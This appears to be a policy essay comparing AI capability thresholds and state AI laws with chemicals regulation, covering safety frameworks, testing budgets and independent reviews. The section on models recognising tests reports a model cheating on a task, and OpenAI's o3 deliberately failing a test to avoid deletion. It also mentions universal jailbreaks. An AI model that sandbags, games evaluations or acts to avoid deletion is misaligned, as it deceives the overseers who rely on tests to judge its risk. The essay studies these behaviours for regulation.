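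The federal government has already reacted to one model's capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June order only set up a voluntary scheme. That month the government also issued an export-control directive to keep non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. In chemicals law, this would count as reducing exposure, which the government tried to do because it could not remove the hazard.

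### How company frameworks trigger safeguards

The state laws rely on thresholds that companies set themselves. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that most company frameworks based these thresholds on capability. A company names a dangerous ability and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, or comes close, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going ahead.

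The best-known case came in May 2025 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They included filters to block dangerous answers about such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar step that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it would help a novice.

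In both cases, doubt led to more protection. EU pesticide law is supposed to work this way too, because missing evidence counts against the applicant, but officials have often extended approvals while they waited for the evidence. The AI companies could act at once partly because their precautions wrongly blocked some questions but kept the products on sale, which is much easier to accept than withdrawing a product.

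Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training or release if a model became too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and provides for regular reports on the risks of its models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed part of one of these reports in October 2026.

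OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" in areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews before release whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Both frameworks use a model's capability, which is similar to a hazard, as the trigger, and then require the company to judge the risk.

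Competition also affects these policies. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has said its measures protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Both positions are reasonable for a single company, since its restraint achieves less if others supply the same dangerous capability. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company judges its own risk against what it expects competitors to do, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

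The state laws make it harder for developers to ignore these policies, but not much harder to change them. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But it can weaken the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California has the same 30-day rule, so Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its commitment to pause even if a framework covered by SB 53 had included it.

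## How far the chemicals record applies to AI triggers

Like hazard triggers, capability thresholds are appealing because officials can apply them without predicting how people will use a product. In the parallel suggested earlier, a model's capability corresponds to a chemical's hazard, and access, safeguards and the number of attackers correspond to exposure. Few writers on AI have tested that parallel, so most of the comparisons below are inferences.

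### Problems the two fields share

Exposure is at least as hard to predict for AI as for pesticides. Laboratories can measure pesticide residues, but an AI company that counts its users still doesn't know how many of them want to build a weapon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Some people may therefore be trying, but we can't tell from this statement how many attempts went unnoticed.

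AI companies, like pesticide manufacturers, produce most of the evidence about their own products. The evaluation group METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but could review and edit the summary.

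Even when an evaluator gets more access, the public may not be able to check its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed an earlier pilot covering several companies, called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

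Pesticide regulators have more power over the companies that supply their data than METR has over AI developers. EU officials could refuse to renew chlorpyrifos's approval if its makers did not answer their questions adequately, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, but this finding did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model.

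The definitions are unsettled too. Anthropic reported in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same models could therefore meet a capability trigger and fall short of a risk trigger, like the reproductive toxicant in the earlier worked example.

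Another METR review covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. If they are right, the estimate of low risk depends heavily on measuring capability correctly, and it will become harder to defend as models improve.

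### How testing changes a model's score

Unlike a molecule's structure, which is the same in every laboratory, a model's score depends on how long the model can work, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models much larger token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table compares the usual token limit with the larger one.

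| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

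The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models. The hacking results matter more for AI law. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not measure their full ability. Newer models also tended to achieve more with large token budgets. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate each new generation's abilities by more than it understated the previous generation's.

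In other ways, the experiment made it easier for the models to succeed. A model got credit if any of its answers was right, and in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks it got feedback on whether each answer was correct. Hackers often get similar feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Someone trying to make a pathogen may have to wait much longer to find out whether they have succeeded.

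Better software can also improve a model without further training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote a scaffold, the program that organises a model's work and gives it tools, for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The small model's accuracy was 71% when the stronger model put little effort into writing the scaffold, and 86% when it put in the most. Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports similar scores with three scaffolds on a coding benchmark that the model had nearly mastered.

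These differences are large enough to change a legal result. If the threshold were 60% on a hacking test, a model that scored 55% with the usual budget and 67% with a larger one would fall below or above it depending on which budget the tester chose.

Toxicologists have a milder version of this problem, since a longer study can reveal harm that a shorter one missed. But the molecule could always cause that harm, whereas a new scaffold or further training can give a model an ability that nobody could have used when officials first tested it.

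Tests are therefore better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. METR measures how long a task models can complete, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes these measurements as lower bounds, even though METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of the models. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR (2026) still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted earlier trends. That may well be right, but a company that wants to stay below a capability threshold needs evidence of an upper limit.

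### Models that recognise a test

A rat in a feeding study reacts to the chemical whatever the study is for, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

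A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic had a judge score internal readouts from Mythos 5.2. The readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company published little about the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

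Other evidence on the direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment, and the post describes its results as very tentative.

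Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A regulator therefore can't correct for test awareness with a standard safety margin like the one toxicologists use for differences between rats and people.

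Most of these experiments measured how models tend to behave, while a capability threshold depends on what they can do. The main danger for such a threshold is sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test. The situation was artificial, so it shows that sandbagging is possible but not that it is common.

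O'Brien points out that much of what evaluators know about sandbagging comes from reading a model's written reasoning. That method has limits. The UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings and monitoring models more closely after release.

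### Useful abilities and published weights

The EU's pesticide cut-offs mostly cover properties that a pesticide doesn't need in order to work. A fungicide can kill mould without causing malformations, so chemists can look for one that does. But an AI model that finds flaws in software for the people who maintain it can find the same flaws for an attacker. Removing the dangerous ability would often remove the useful one, so eliminating the hazard, the best option in PAN UK's hierarchy of control, would mean giving up much more with AI than with pesticides.

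Harmful and legitimate uses may be easier to separate in biology, since few people need instructions for making a lethal pathogen. Amodei says Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards, partly because trials of how much its models help people with biological tasks gave worrying results. But a filter that blocks weapons advice can also block a vaccine researcher, so deciding what to block still takes judgement.

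A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards overnight or shut off access, whereas a pesticide manufacturer can't control how a farmer uses a drum it has already sold. AI safeguards are also improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But testers could still bypass every system in some way.

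Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and people can remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies. Published weights therefore resemble the persistent pollutants that EU law bars without exception. By analogy, a regulator could demand stronger evidence of safety before publication than before a hosted release. This inference is limited because published weights, unlike a pollutant in a river, also have benefits. They let independent researchers study a model and small companies adapt it.

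### The lack of a casualty record

AI has nothing like the dose experiments that toxicologists use to set a safe level. The closest equivalent is an uplift study, which tests whether people do better at a harmful task with a model than with existing tools. O'Brien considers such studies strong evidence of real-world risk, but they are slow and need human subjects, so they can rarely be done before a release. Researchers also have no agreed way to convert a gain in a supervised exercise into a number of attacks per year.

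AI regulators also have little experience to learn from, whereas Sri Lanka chose which pesticides to ban by counting deaths in its hospitals. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, its confidence rested partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. That is some evidence about common failures but almost none about rare disasters. Even if a model had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster each year, it would have about a 98% chance of causing none in eight weeks.

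Because of the lack of casualties from AI, a precise-looking estimate of its risk deserves less trust than an acceptable daily intake for a chemical. When officials got the safe level for bisphenol A badly wrong, they had hundreds of new studies to correct it with. The lack of casualties is still no reason to delay regulating AI until some occur.

### Two models under three rules

Two equally capable models can fare very differently depending on the rule. In this example, which uses invented figures, each model would add 1 in 40,000 to an attacker's chance of carrying out a successful biological attack. One company hosts its model with safeguards, and the other publishes its model's weights. As in the earlier example, 20 people a year would seek a model's help, and the government accepts a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000.

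The earlier calculation gave a maximum of 1 in 200,000 per person for a model without safeguards, so the government makes this its capability threshold. Both models are at five times the threshold. The three rules are:

- a hazard trigger that bans any model above the threshold
- a risk trigger that bans a model only if its estimated risk exceeds the limit
- a staged rule that requires an assessment of any model above the threshold before release, and allows it only if the risk would stay within the limit even if its safeguards failed twice as often as they do in tests

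If the hosted model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the yearly risk is:

20 × 0.1 ÷ 40,000 = 0.00005, or 0.5 in 10,000

The verdicts change as the safeguards become less reliable.

| Attempts stopped | Yearly risk in 10,000 | Hazard trigger | Risk trigger | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| 90% | 0.5 | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| 85% | 0.75 | Ban | Allow | Ban |
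| 80% | 1 | Ban | Allow | Ban |
| 70% | 1.5 | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| None (published weights) | 5 | Ban | Ban | Ban |

The hosted model needs safeguards that stop 80% of attempts under the risk trigger and 90% under the staged rule. Under the hazard trigger, better safeguards make no difference, so the company has less reason to improve them. The staged rule also requires no assessment of models below the threshold, whereas the risk trigger requires a risk estimate for every model.

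Testers may not be able to tell 80% reliability from 90%, and reliability can change suddenly. A torn glove exposes one farmworker, but anyone can use a universal jailbreak once it is public. Suppose the safeguards normally stop 90% of attempts, but for one month a year they stop none because the company has not yet fixed a jailbreak. They then stop 82.5% on average, so the model passes the risk trigger but fails the staged rule. If the fix takes two months, the average falls to 75% and the model fails both.

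For the model with published weights, the result depends on how many people would try to misuse it. If only four would, its risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000 and the risk trigger would allow it. The decision would depend on an intelligence estimate of that number, which few outsiders could check, and nobody could reverse the decision if the true number turned out to be 20.

Judging each model separately can also mislead. Chemical regulators made a similar mistake when they restricted one bisphenol and left its close relatives on sale. Once the second company has published its weights, people blocked by the hosted model's safeguards can use the published model instead, so all 20 attackers have a capable model. A law that counted only the danger each new model added might then allow any number of equally capable models, with or without safeguards.

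### Defining the capability

The nine-year wait for the EU's endocrine criteria suggests that AI lawmakers should settle how to test for a capability before a ban depends on it. To be testable, a definition such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" would also have to specify the tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts and score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators state these conditions and report results across a range of budgets. A law could require testing until the scores stop rising, or up to the amount a well-funded attacker might spend.

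A dangerous model could appear before experts agree on a good definition. A detailed test also lets companies train models to pass it, and its questions may leak into training data. In the meantime, lawmakers can reduce both problems by requiring disclosure and security measures based on compute or revenue, as several US states do. An agency could then publish and update the test conditions while keeping the questions secret. A newly discovered danger would still not trigger an automatic ban, so the agency might also need an emergency power to delay a release.

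### Choosing between a ban and an assessment

METR's review of automated research shows why the consequence of a trigger matters. If crossing the early warning threshold had brought an automatic ban, Anthropic might have lost the use of models that METR considered low-risk, and it would have had a strong reason to dispute whether the models had crossed the threshold. A threshold that leads only to an assessment can be low and somewhat imprecise without doing much damage.

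Companies often benefited from delay in the pesticide reviews. An AI law could avoid this by forbidding release until the assessment is complete, which would give the company a reason to finish it quickly. This assumes that the assessors have enough staff, which both EFSA and the EPA sometimes lacked.

Supporters of a ban can object that an assessment means little when nobody can estimate the risk well. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk from misalignment was low, but considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If an assessor can neither confirm nor disprove a company's estimate, the company will probably get its way. This objection is strongest for published weights, because a mistake there is permanent. A ban on publishing the weights of models above a well-tested threshold would be easier to justify than a ban on hosting those models.

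### Limiting exceptions

Governments used pesticide law's broad emergency authorisations far more than its narrow exceptions. An AI rule would face the same pressure to use broad exemptions, especially for models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the compliance framework Anthropic created alongside its main safety policy because it has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

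An exemption for internal use could leave much of the danger unregulated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from the company's own. A narrower exception could specify the permitted users, the purpose and an expiry date. For example, a company might give vetted security teams 90 days' access to a model too dangerous for general release so that they can repair software.

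Narrow exceptions can be too rigid in a crisis. If criminals obtain a powerful hacking model, defenders may need a similar one within hours, for a purpose lawmakers did not foresee. Officials could have a general emergency power for such cases, but the record of pesticide authorisations suggests they would be tempted to renew it routinely. Requiring fresh evidence and a public explanation each time would make routine renewal harder, though some of the evidence might have to stay secret.

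### Planning for review

An approval with no expiry date, like a US pesticide residue limit, would be especially unsuitable for AI, because better tools can make an approved model more dangerous. In the example, a new scaffold that doubled each attacker's added chance of success to 1 in 20,000 would double the hosted model's risk. With safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, the model would then be exactly at the limit, where it would still pass the risk trigger but fail the staged rule.

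Lawmakers could therefore require new tests both at fixed intervals and after particular events, such as a public jailbreak or a large rise in a model's scores when it uses new tools. They could also require a company to explain any change to its thresholds and show which of its existing models would have crossed the old ones, because a company could otherwise avoid crossing a threshold by moving it.

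Frequent reviews would take skilled evaluators away from new models, which are often more dangerous than old ones. The EU's backlog of pesticide renewals shows how easily reviews pile up. Many hosted models also leave the market within a year or two, so some reviews would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Reviews triggered by events would waste less effort, though someone would have to notice the events. Models with published weights can remain in use long after their developers stop working on them, but a later review can only prompt better defences against them. The review that could prevent harm from these models has to happen before publication, with the best tools and the largest testing budget available.
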